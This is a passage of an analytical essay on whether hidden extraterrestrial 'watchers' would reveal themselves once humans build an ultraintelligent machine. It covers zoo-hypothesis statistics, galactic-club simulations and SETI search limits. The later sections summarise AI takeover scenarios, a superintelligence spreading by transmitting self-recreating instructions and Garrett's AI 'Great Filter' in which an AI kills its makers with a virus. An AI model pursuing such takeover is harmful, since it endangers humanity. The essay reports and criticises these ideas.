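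They then did this with real estimates in two ways. Published guesses for *N* range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues first picked a published value for each term at random, multiplied the values, and repeated the process. The median result was 100 civilisations, but *N* was below 1 in 30% of cases, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the galaxy.

They based the other calculation on their own judgement of how little we know. The largest uncertainty is the origin of life. Nobody knows how the first living thing formed, how much suitable material it needed or how often the necessary reactions happen, and they judged that reasonable estimates of the rate span at least 200 powers of ten. They centred their range on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous. The mean of *N* was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone was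 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the whole observable universe.

These figures don't yet take account of the silence. Sandberg and colleagues revised them for various kinds of evidence, each taken separately.

| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
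| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars hardly matters. Nearly all the movement comes from the absence of settlers, which is Hart's Fact A again.

A range of 200 powers of ten for the rate at which life begins may be too wide. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) used a much narrower range and got an empty galaxy only 36% of the time. However, it left out rates so low that we would expect no life in the observable universe, for the practical reason that no observation could tell such rates apart. When De Visscher put very low rates back in, the figure rose to about 95%. Sandberg and colleagues found that their result barely changed if they made life start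 ten billion times as readily, because their range still included extremely low rates. With the most optimistic published value for every other term, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

The last row of the table assumes that we would notice settlers, but under the zoo hypothesis we would not. Sandberg and colleagues allow for this by including a chance that all other civilisations are invisible to us for the same reason. A simplified version starts with their 52% chance that we are alone and supposes that other civilisations would have become obvious by now unless they were hiding. If we had thought it 50% likely that any others would hide successfully, then having seen none, we should put the chance that we are alone at 68% and the chance that they are hiding at 32%. If we had thought it 10% likely, the figures are 92% and 8%. At 1% they are 99% and 1%. The probability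 of Good's watchers therefore depends mainly on how likely we think it is that other civilisations could stay completely hidden.

### One dissenter is enough

A single message or spacecraft would end the secrecy. If 500 civilisations each independently had a 99% chance of obeying the rule, the chance that all obeyed would be under 1%. The novelist Olaf Stapledon saw the difficulty in *Star Maker*, where different races tend to want different policies for the galaxy. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch quote him and add that the rules may have had to last for billions of years. The stars also circle the galaxy at different rates, as Brin pointed out, so our neighbours keep changing, and a rule that held in only one region would not protect us for long.

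Centauri Dreams reports a practical problem that the science-fiction writer James Cambias raised. A civilisation that kept us in a kind of zoo would have to tell other travellers to keep out. Shooting at approaching ships would be clumsy and might provoke their owners to shoot back. If it posted a notice that strangers could read from a distance, we might be able to read it too.

All this would be easier if one civilisation had come first and taught the rest. In *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, Hair (2011) examined how long the first might have had the galaxy to itself. Hair repeatedly drew the times at which civilisations appear from a bell curve and measured the gap between the first and the second. In these simulations, the first could be alone for as long as 300 million years, which seems long enough to prepare for the others.

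Duncan Forgan, an astronomer, objected that the first civilisation also has to reach them. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, repeated Hair's simulations with up to 10,000 civilisations and 10,000 runs of each, and gave every civilisation a random place in a ring around the galaxy's centre, between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years out. For each civilisation and the next to appear, he calculated

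H = c²t² − d²,

where *t* is the time between them, *d* the distance and *c* the speed of light. If *H* is positive, a signal from the earlier one can arrive before the later one is able to receive it, so the newcomer grows up under the existing rules. If *H* is negative, it has time to form habits of its own. Two civilisations on opposite sides of the ring are about 52,000 light-years apart, for example, so a newcomer that appears 40,000 years after the other starts out uninfluenced.

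In the simulations, *H* kept switching between positive and negative, so the "chain of culture" from one civilisation to the next broke repeatedly. Forgan also ran more realistic simulations that modelled the ages and composition of stars. When civilisations were rare, the chain broke in all 30 runs, and it did worse when they were common.

If a link is broken, an older civilisation may still be there to influence the newcomer, so Forgan (2016) then counted whole groups in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*. He used a wider ring and gave civilisations limited lifetimes. Each run began with the earliest civilisation as leader, and every civilisation its signals reached while both were alive joined its group. The earliest of those left over then led another group, and so on. A single group at the end would be a "Galactic Club", and several would be "cliques".

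When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years, a thousand of them still formed about three groups if they all appeared within a few million years of one another. If they appeared over hundreds of millions of years, almost every civilisation was a group of one until there were more than 300 of them, because each usually died out before the next appeared. Five hundred civilisations formed a single club only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Hair had wanted a wide spread of starting times, to give the first civilisation a long lead. Forgan found that a narrow spread was better for forming a single club, but thought it unlikely that civilisations would appear so close together.

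Forgan concludes that even one ancient, long-lived civilisation could not unite the galaxy, but his model doesn't show this. He drew lifetimes at random, so the first civilisation was not necessarily long-lived. Light crosses the ring he modelled in about 65,000 years. By Forgan's own test, a founder that appeared 300 million years before anyone else and never died would have reached every later civilisation in time. Good imagined founders of that kind, with makers who lived almost for ever and machines that might outlast them. The simulations are much stronger evidence against a zoo run by civilisations that come and go.

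But Forgan's test covers only whether the newcomers could have heard the rule, not whether they would obey it. He suggests that if the whole galaxy follows one policy, some group probably imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of others. He also allows that we may simply live in the territory of a clique that avoids contact. Such a clique could keep ships away, but it could not stop us from picking up signals sent from outside its territory.

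Machines might be better at keeping a secret. Good had argued in 1962 that machines could exchange information so fast that several would act as one. If the old civilisations' machines had merged into a single mind, no one would be left to disagree about staying hidden. De Visscher calculated a 48% chance that our galaxy contains detectable machine intelligence and a 16% chance that it contains only the biological kind, which would make machines the likelier watchers. But De Visscher assumed that machines typically last a thousand times as long, and counted any galaxy with both kinds towards the machine figure.

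Distance is a problem for this reply, because two halves of a mind 50,000 light-years apart would wait 100,000 years for an answer to any question, and the faster they thought, the longer the wait would seem. In practice they would be separate minds with the same ancestor. They might still agree if every copy carried the same fixed constitution and checked itself for errors. This version of the reply is better because it needs no conversation, but it requires the machines never to change their minds about the rule while they improve in every other respect. It also covers only the copies, which would have to find any machine that another species built independently, and persuade or stop it, before it sent its first message.

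### What a search could find

The zoo hypothesis can't be tested if the keepers can control everything we see. The aerospace engineer Kelvin Long considered one way they might do this, with a shell around the Solar System that filters out artificial signals and lets starlight through. He calculated that a shell at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about three times as much as the Sun, even if it were only 100 metres thick and as light as aerogel. Both Voyager spacecraft have passed that distance and are still sending back data, so there is no solid shell there. But the keepers could have put it further out, or could tamper with our instruments instead. Ball wrote in 1985 that if others are meddling in our affairs, we can no longer trust our own experiments. He put such ideas outside science, though he added that this did not make them wrong.

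Watchers who obey the physics we know should be easier to detect. Any civilisation that uses energy gives off waste heat, and the more energy it uses, the more heat it has to hide. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch also expect a galaxy full of travellers to produce a lot of debris, some of which should have drifted into the Solar System. A thorough search might find it, and if it found nothing, a crowded galaxy would seem less plausible.

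The widest search so far for waste heat from civilisations covered about 100,000 other galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. A civilisation that governed its whole galaxy but used only 1% of the starlight would have gone undetected.

Radio searches have excluded even less. Astronomers have been listening since 1960, and IBTimes UK's *'Far Less Developed'* reports no confirmed signal from any of the large projects, which include Breakthrough Listen at Oxford. According to Sandberg and colleagues, we could detect ordinary transmissions like our own from about 60 light-years away, and powerful beams aimed at us from between 100 and 4,800 light-years, depending on the equipment. Even 4,800 light-years is a small fraction of the galaxy's width. Centauri Dreams describes work by Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar showing that, after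 decades of surveys, the search has hardly begun. Up to 2026, the searches had made it unlikely that anyone nearby was sending us a strong, continuous signal. Good never supposed that anyone was, and all these surveys would have missed small, silent craft in our own neighbourhood.

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think that continued exploration might settle within half a century whether we live in a zoo or an empty galaxy. It would help to find life on Mars or a moon of Saturn that had clearly begun independently of ours. That would rule out the tiny rates for the origin of life that make the galaxy look empty in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation. Intelligence could still be rare, since complex cells or large brains may be the difficult step. But Good's belief that life begins easily would no longer rest on a single case, and the silence would be harder to explain unless other civilisations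 were deliberately keeping quiet.

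## Whether building the machine would bring them into the open

Suppose watchers exist and have stayed hidden. For Good's prediction to come true, they must also find out about our machine quickly, think it worth responding to, and respond by speaking to us.

### How near they would have to be

Neither news of the machine nor a reply to it can travel faster than light. A planet 50 light-years away is close by galactic standards, but an exchange of messages with it would take 100 years, as Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* The table gives the shortest possible delay between the machine's completion and the watchers' response.

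| Where the watchers are | Reply by radio | Arrival of a ship at a tenth of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | Up to about 70 minutes | Up to about 7 hours |
| Outer edge of the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 14 hours | 3 days |
| Nearest star, 4.2 light-years away | 8 years | 46 years |
| 50 light-years away | 100 years | 550 years |
| Centre of the galaxy, about 26,000 light-years away | 52,000 years | 286,000 years |

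"Soon" can hardly mean a century, so Good's claim requires observers or probes in the Solar System, or at least around the nearest few stars. A fast intelligence explosion would require them to be closer still. If several years of progress happened in one year, as Davidson and Houlden thought probable, observers at the nearest star would learn of the machine only after its successors had far surpassed it. If improvement took decades, they would still have time to take part.

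More distant watchers could try to anticipate the machine. Good thought they would have "excellent judgment" about our future behaviour, since they would be extremely intelligent and would have seen many other civilisations emerge. But if people build the machine in 2030, a message arriving that year from 50 light-years away must have left in 1980, when the watchers' latest news from Earth dated from 1930. We had radio stations then but no electronic computers. Watchers 10 light-years away would have much more useful news, from 2010. Good believed that the machine usually follows within a century or so of widespread electronics. Distant watchers using a rule like that might predict the right century, but they would be unlikely to predict the right decade.

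Listeners would also need to understand what they received. Baum and colleagues thought that advanced listeners could pick up our earliest radio transmissions from 100 light-years away and our television from 50. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, cites other estimates as low as 25 light-years, and one team that thought listeners in another star system would need an extremely large antenna. He adds that a signal may be strong enough to detect but too faint to decipher. Our newer digital transmissions are even harder to understand because, as *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) notes, they look like noise to anyone without the key. An ultraintelligent machine in a data centre, connected to the world by cable, would add almost nothing to the signals that leak into space, so distant listeners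 would probably have to learn of it from news broadcasts.

Probes in the Solar System would avoid most of these difficulties, but they might still miss a machine that its makers kept secret. The futurist Allen Tough set up a website inviting any aliens already watching us to get in touch, perhaps by e-mail. De Magalhães doubted that they could, since a probe would have to exchange data with a computer on Earth to use the internet. Good's tiny spacecraft might be able to do this, because they could land here.

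A probe that learned of the machine would have to decide what to do without consulting anyone far away. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a later paper by Kuiper, puts the shortest meaningful interval for a galaxy-wide community at about 100,000 years, because a message from the centre takes about 30,000 years to reach our region. Our species has existed for roughly three of these intervals. Good's fixed constitution, with copies held everywhere, solves the problem of delay, but whoever wrote it must have decided what to do about machines like ours before humans existed.

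### Whether the machine would worry them

Good feared that we would become "obstreperous" once we had the machine. At first, though, we would have only one planet, while the watchers would have a galaxy's resources and machines perhaps 100 million years old. A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, similarly wrote in 2025 that any aliens had presumably gone through their own intelligence explosion thousands or millions of years ago.

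The strength of this objection depends partly on whether machine intelligence has a limit. If it has none, the old machines have been improving all that time and ours may never catch up. If it has one, our machine might reach it within a few years and be as intelligent as the old ones, though with far fewer resources. It could then threaten a small probe in the asteroid belt, but it would be little threat to a galactic government.

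The danger to the government would come later, if we spread. In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, Kuiper and Morris (1977) thought we would most likely colonise our part of the galaxy if technology kept growing and nobody interfered. An ultraintelligent machine would presumably make this happen sooner. But a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years to reach the nearest star, and watchers already in the Solar System could see it leave, so they would have decades to respond.

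A civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it expands, which Baum and colleagues give as a reason to act sooner. An intelligence explosion would make delay riskier still, because the machine might learn to defend itself within months. But this reasoning implies that watchers who fear the machine should send in Good's galactic police force before we finish it, when stopping us would be easiest.

Curiosity would explain the timing better. De Visscher suggests that an artificial intelligence elsewhere might value one that humans had developed independently, if its algorithms were different enough to teach the other something. Contact before we finished would spoil this, since we would probably copy what the watchers already had. They would therefore have good reason to wait until we had built the machine and then examine it promptly. This motive fits Good's date without assuming that the watchers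 fear us. But they could study the machine, or copy it, and leave without telling us anything.

### Speaking, and the alternatives

Alarmed watchers would have other choices besides an announcement, and most of them would be hard for us to notice.

| Response | Why watchers might choose it | What people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A threat deters only those who know about it | An unmistakable message |
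| Quiet sabotage | It keeps the secret | Failures that look like ordinary ones |
| Destruction | It ends the danger permanently | Perhaps nothing before it was too late |
| Containment | It stops us from spreading without killing us | Nothing until our spacecraft tried to leave |
| Indifference | We pose no threat | Nothing |

Good overlooked the ways the watchers could act secretly, although one of his own remarks suggests one. He wrote in *The Chief Entities* that scientists could already control aggression in monkeys with electrodes in the brain, so presumably it could also be controlled in "homo self-styled 'sapiens'". Watchers who could calm us without our noticing would not have to reveal themselves when we became difficult.

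Sabotage, however, would have to work every time. If the watchers had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt to build the machine, and companies and governments made 20 separate attempts, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. An announcement could reach every developer at once and might influence them for centuries. This is probably the best reason to think the watchers would speak. Good expected fear of retaliation to govern our behaviour in space, and we would have to know about a police force to fear it.

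But the watchers need to deter only whoever makes the decisions. If the machine were already in charge, a private message to it would be enough, and people might never learn of it. The watchers would also have to weigh the effect on us. Good thought an early announcement might lead to chaos, and Baum and colleagues suggest that friendly aliens might reveal themselves slowly to avoid a collapse of our culture. Such a disclosure could begin soon after the machine was built and remain ambiguous for decades, which would make the prediction much harder to check.

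According to Centauri Dreams, one of the wilder possibilities Brin listed is that somebody has quarantined us because we are dangerous. Long thinks that watchers would monitor our spacecraft engines closely, since any engine powerful enough for interstellar travel can also serve as a weapon, and that they might decide whether to let us go further. Neither idea requires contact when we build an ultraintelligent machine, because a guard at the edge of the Solar System could wait until we tried to pass.

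The worst alternative is that the watchers would destroy us, and they might do it for unselfish reasons. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who value every civilisation equally and conclude that ours threatens the others. They might prefer us to change, but destroy us if they thought we couldn't. Good expected the Chief Entities to have sympathy for all forms of life, but even that sympathy could lead them to act against us if our machine endangered everyone else.

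Ball took some comfort from our survival. He reasoned that if somebody could easily destroy us and has not, we are worth more to them alive or do little harm to what they are doing. De Magalhães similarly thinks that watchers who have left us alone are more likely to be cooperative. But any watchers have so far seen a species that could not threaten them. Ball also argued that contact rarely destroys a culture unless the two are at a similar stage of development, which he thought made us safe. An ultraintelligent machine might bring us close enough to the watchers' stage that this difference would no longer protect us.

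Any civilisations watching us may not care about contact. Kuiper's paper compares us to an isolated people in the Amazon who discover that an industrial society exists. They would have to walk to its nearest outpost, and even then they might be met with indifference. On this view, contact would come when we travelled to the watchers, and building an ultraintelligent machine at home would not bring them to us any sooner.

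### Other things they might be waiting for

Kuiper and Morris agreed with Good that watchers might wait for us to pass a threshold, but the threshold they proposed was a level of knowledge, because they thought that full contact would cut short our own development. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Prime Directive* (2015), Robert Rood explained that the watchers might want to avoid this for their own sake, because new ideas are the only thing we could offer them.

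An intelligence explosion might carry our knowledge past such a threshold within a few years, but it might equally give the watchers a reason to stay quiet for longer. If they want ideas that we reached independently, the years just after the explosion would be the worst time to interrupt, because they would be the most productive in our history. Such watchers might let the machine work alone for a century before speaking, whereas Good's watchers would speak soon after it was built because it made us dangerous.

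Some proposed thresholds for contact have little to do with knowledge. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) mentions travel at the speed of light and a conversation with a nearby probe. Baum and colleagues add a sustained effort to send messages to the stars, sustainable development and international unity. In Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, careful visitors wait until they are confident that contact would not lead us to kill one another, destroy our culture or worship them. By that standard, the upheaval of an intelligence explosion would be a reason to delay contact.

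| What the watchers are waiting for | Had we reached it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Radio, or some other sign of basic technology | Yes |
| A sustained effort to send messages to the stars | No, only occasional transmissions |
| A conversation with a nearby probe | No |
| Sustainable development or international unity | No |
| A certain level of knowledge | Impossible to tell without knowing the level |
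| An ultraintelligent machine | No |
| Travel between the stars | No |

According to Centauri Dreams, Wandel asks who can know what level of technology the watchers would want us to reach. Good proposed an answer but gave little reason to prefer it to the others. Its main advantage is that we can check it once somebody builds the machine.

### Asking them to answer

In 2015, De Magalhães proposed testing the zoo hypothesis without waiting for any such event, by having ordinary radio and television stations broadcast an invitation to whoever might be watching. He reasoned that watchers who study us must already monitor our broadcasts, so they would notice the message and be able to understand it. Because the message would go out through existing stations, it would need no new equipment and would not reveal us to anyone who could not already hear us.

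He worked out how to give the signal the best chance of leaving the Earth. AM radio usually fails to get through the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so he preferred high-frequency television. He wanted stations to transmit in winter, just before sunrise and at high latitudes, because the ionosphere blocks least then and there. Many stations would repeat the same message, and the organisers would keep records that could last for thousands of years. The message would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that we wanted to talk, and ask for help in surviving dangers such as nuclear war. The watchers could reply on the same frequencies.

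De Magalhães did not expect an answer, and he admitted that silence could mean that nobody was there, or that the watchers had missed the message or ignored it. He thought that ignoring it would change their relationship with us, because they would have refused a request for help instead of merely declining to interfere. If we later found out, he suggested, they would owe us a justification.

The invitation is a fair test only of watchers who are waiting for us to ask. Good's watchers are waiting for an ultraintelligent machine, and would presumably take no more notice of an invitation than of our other broadcasts. It is also unclear why a request would impress them if they had ignored decades of films and news about alien contact. The test is inexpensive, though, and could be repeated after an ultraintelligent machine existed, when Good's watchers would be more willing to answer.

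### Warning the neighbours

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, posted on the LessWrong forum on 12 November 2025, Miller and avturchin (2025) proposed a very different message, warning other civilisations that Earth might soon produce a superintelligence hostile to them. They argued that the superintelligence could spread fastest by transmitting instructions that would recreate it wherever somebody followed them. The warning would tell listeners not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they had verified who was in control there.

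Miller and avturchin took seriously the possibility that aliens already watch us in secret. They thought such watchers would be unlikely to let us create a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They could not tell whether the watchers would stop us peacefully or annihilate us, but hoped that a warning message would make them treat us better. The message would also ask its recipients to treat an AI well if that AI had treated its creators well, which might give a hostile AI a reason to spare us.

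*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggested aiming the warning at distant civilisations, including some in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, because nearby ones probably knew about us already. In the discussion below it, a defender of the plan argued that if Andromeda's inhabitants refused to follow instructions from Earth, the AI would have to send ships. At 90% of the speed of light, these would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, leaving the inhabitants plenty of time to prepare.

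Critics doubted that anyone could hear the warning. One asked whether we could get it even to a civilisation like ours at the nearest star, and what the equipment would cost. Supporters replied that advanced civilisations might have enormous receivers, perhaps as large as a planetary system. Another critic pointed out that civilisations this advanced would already have safe AI or be AI themselves, so they would hardly need the warning. This is the most damaging objection, because the civilisations that could benefit from the warning are the least able to receive it.

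*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* also appeared on the EA Forum, where a supporter replied that the broadcast was mainly meant to influence our own AI. He compared it to shouting through an open window that an intruder is about to kill you, when neither you nor the intruder knows whether police are outside. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a shout can alert police who would otherwise know nothing, whereas watchers in the Solar System would already know about the AI. If the nearest listeners were thousands of light-years away, nobody could arrive in time to save us. An AI clever enough to take over the Earth could presumably work this out.

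The warning is also risky, because it would reveal that our planet might be a danger to others. Miller and avturchin argue that it would not give away our position, since the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. But signs of life alone would not necessarily mark us as a threat. Baum and colleagues had recommended avoiding the appearance of rapid expansion, in case another civilisation struck first. The watchers would learn nothing new from a warning if Good was right about them, but if he was wrong about how near they are, it might frighten someone who would never have noticed us.

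### What the silence shows so far

Nobody has announced themselves, and Bayes's rule gives a way to work out how much this should lower our confidence in the watchers. Let *p* be the probability we gave to their existence beforehand, and *q* the probability that they would have appeared by now if they existed. Silence is certain if there are no watchers, and has a probability of 1 − *q* if there are. The revised probability is therefore

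p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)].

As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 1% and *q* is 30%. Then the revised probability is

0.01 × 0.7 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99) = 0.007 ÷ 0.997,

or about 0.7%. Decades of silence have reduced the probability by less than a third. Neither input is an estimate, and the next table shows what happens when they change.

| Chance that watchers would have appeared by now (q) | Revised probability, starting from 1% | Revised probability, starting from 20% |
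|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

*q* depends mostly on the threshold for contact. If the watchers planned to greet any species that invented radio, they have had more than a century to do it, and *q* should be high. If they are waiting for an ultraintelligent machine, *q* is close to zero, because no machine has met Good's definition.

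The 30% could be a mixture of the two. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that we have already passed the watchers' threshold, and a 90% chance that they would have spoken by now if we have. Multiplying these gives 30%. The silence then lowers the probability of watchers with an early threshold from 0.33% to about 0.03%, while the probability of watchers with a later threshold, such as Good's, stays at about 0.67%.

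Silence after somebody builds the machine would be more informative. If we were 80% sure that Good's watchers would announce themselves within ten years, ten quiet years would cut the probability that they exist from 0.67% to about 0.13%. If we thought they were twice as likely to choose one of the quiet responses as to speak, the probability would fall only to about 0.45%. We would also have to agree on when the ten years began. AI may surpass people in one field after another, with no obvious day on which it becomes ultraintelligent. The watchers might also care more about what it could do to them than about whether it meets Good's definition.

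Contact within ten years of the machine being built would be strong evidence for Good's theory, which puts the chance of it at 80%. If hidden watchers were instead going to make contact at a random moment in the next 10,000 years, the chance of it falling in those ten years would be only one in a thousand. Contact in that period would therefore favour Good's explanation by 800 to one.

But we would first have to check that the announcement was real. An ultraintelligent machine, or somebody using one, might forge a convincing message from space. If there were even a 1% chance of such a forgery in those ten years, it would be nearly twice as likely as a genuine announcement from Good's watchers, given the illustrative figures above. A spacecraft that people could examine would be much harder to fake, and watchers close enough to answer "soon" should be able to provide one.

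## Other ways a machine intelligence could change the chances of contact

Good's prediction fails if nobody is watching us, but an intelligence explosion could still affect whether we meet another civilisation. Other civilisations may have had intelligence explosions, which would change what there is to find. After an explosion here, our civilisation might also send out machines to find them.

### Why most minds might be machines

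Good suspected that the Chief Entities might be machines. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick gave a general argument for this in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), where he proposed that we live in a "postbiological universe" in which most intelligence is artificial. He estimated the maximum age of a civilisation today at between 1.7 and 8 billion years. He expected any society that can raise its intelligence to do so, because otherwise it will lose out to competitors. A society with electronic computers should therefore become a machine civilisation within a few thousand years. If the machines last for a billion years, the biological stage takes up about a millionth of the civilisation's history, so only about one civilisation in a million would be biological at any given time.

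That figure assumes that every civilisation's machines last a billion years, but the conclusion holds under a much weaker assumption. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each spend 1,000 years in the biological stage, and that only one of them leaves machines that survive for a billion years. The biological stages add up to a million years, against a billion for the machines, so a civilisation found at a random moment would still be 1,000 times as likely to be machine as biological. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, since slow improvement over a thousand years would be enough.

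This argument depends on Dick's principle, for which Earth is our only example, and an unfinished one. Dick admits there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve and that he is extrapolating from trends on Earth. People might refuse to build such machines on moral grounds, though he expects their objections to weaken over time. He quotes MacGowan and Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that a society could avoid domination by its machines only by keeping them clearly less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories. A society would have to keep doing this for as long as it lasted.

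The astronomers Seth Shostak and Martin Rees and the philosopher Susan Schneider have also argued that any intelligence we meet will probably be artificial. If so, astronomers may be looking in the wrong places. Machines can tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, so they don't need a warm, wet planet around a Sun-like star, and Dick thinks they would probably prefer to live elsewhere. He also doubts that they would want to talk to "embryonic biologicals like humans". We might have to intercept messages they send one another, which would be harder than picking up a signal aimed at us. Rees, quoted in Centauri Dreams, warns that we can't tell whether radio silence means that advanced civilisations are absent or that they prefer to be quiet.

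If extraterrestrial machines are silent because they ignore biological beings, as Dick suggests, they might take an interest in us once we had built a machine of their own kind, at about the time Good predicted. Dick does not draw this conclusion himself.

A fast explosion could also make civilisations harder to detect. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, argues that astronomers should care less about how long a civilisation lasts than about how long our instruments can detect it. Suppose that we can detect technology between a lowest level *K*_min and a highest level *K*_max, and that a civilisation's technology grows exponentially at a rate α. It then stays detectable for

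τ = (1/α) × ln(*K*_max/*K*_min).

If the highest level is 1,000 times the lowest, a civilisation growing by 2% a year is detectable for about 350 years. One growing by 20% a year is detectable for 38 years, and one that doubles every year for only ten. The light from those ten years would be very unlikely to reach another civilisation while it was looking.

*K*_max is the formula's weak point, because more advanced technology may not be harder to see if it gives off more waste heat. The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate, but a civilisation whose growth levelled off within the detectable range would stay visible for as long as it lasted.

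*Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) recommends responding to a short window by searching for signals across the whole electromagnetic spectrum and for signals that are not light, and by using AI to look for patterns that people would not think of. This is sensible even if the window is long, since nobody knows what a machine civilisation would emit.

### Whether superintelligence ends civilisations

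The fear that AI might destroy its makers has long been part of the search for other civilisations. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) reports that scientists at the first American-Soviet conference on the search, in 1971, spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy our world.

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, has used this fear to explain why we have not heard from other civilisations. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that AI is a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops almost every civilisation from spreading through space. He argues that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, because software can improve with few physical constraints, while a settlement on another planet that could survive without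 help from home might take centuries. Until a species has several such settlements, it cannot lose one and learn from the disaster. Garrett expects almost all civilisations to develop superintelligence before they reach that point.

He imagines two ways they might then die. Rival powers might hand military decisions to AI, which could escalate a conflict into nuclear war before anyone could stop it. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers used too much space and energy, and release a virus to kill them.

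From this Garrett estimates that a civilisation can communicate for only 100 to 200 years. He puts that lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation. The astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1, and he takes an optimistic 0.1 for the terms that cover life, intelligence and technology together, so

*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*,

which gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. Radio telescopes that look at small patches of sky would hardly ever find so few.

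A short lifetime is compatible with the silence, but so are many other explanations. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below his 0.1. If they are right, the galaxy would be silent even if AI never harmed anyone, so the silence is poor evidence that superintelligence is deadly.

His figures also imply an extremely reliable filter. If *N* is 0.01*L*, a new civilisation appears every 100 years on average, or ten million in the past billion years. If even one in a million escaped the filter, ten civilisations would have survived, and each would probably have had time to cross the galaxy.

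The most serious difficulty is that a machine might outlive the people it killed. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) accepts that the window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but suggests that the machines that replace them could explore their own planetary systems and perhaps travel to other stars. A nuclear war might destroy the machines too, but the virus would leave them in control of a planet. Garrett himself says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of visible civilisations on that scale as further evidence for a filter. But this filter would also have to stop the machines, and most of his argument explains only why their makers would die.

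The machines might survive but choose to stay at home. The astronomer Sergei Popov suggested in 2026 that civilisations would delegate their biggest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in spreading through the galaxy if the only motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that an AI would have good practical reasons to expand, such as storing copies of its knowledge far enough apart that no single disaster could destroy them all. Sending probes would also take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year would need about 10,000 years to send one to each of the roughly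 10,000 stars within 100 light-years.

Ivliev therefore moves the filter, proposing that civilisations usually fail before they have an industry in space that AI can run and extend by itself. He predicts that any that get past this point spread quietly, with small probes and little waste. He treats the absence of such probes near us as evidence that no old civilisation in our part of the galaxy got that far. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the probes would be difficult to notice, because nobody has searched the Solar System thoroughly enough to say that they are absent.

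### The price of a universe

An ultraintelligent machine might also search for other civilisations. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can do, and they allowed a few thousand years for this. An intelligence explosion might shorten that time considerably.

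The plan begins on Mercury, with a square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam energy back, which speeds up the mining. If each batch of collectors takes five years to make and position, the machines take the planet apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. The swarm of collectors then captures a large part of the Sun's output.

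The swarm then powers launchers that fire the probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds whatever comes next. Armstrong and Sandberg thought a replicator could weigh as little as 30 grams, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. They took their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a cautious 1980 design. Most of a probe's launch weight is fuel for slowing down at its destination. The table shows how long the swarm would need to power all the launches.

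| Rocket used for slowing down | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Matter and antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

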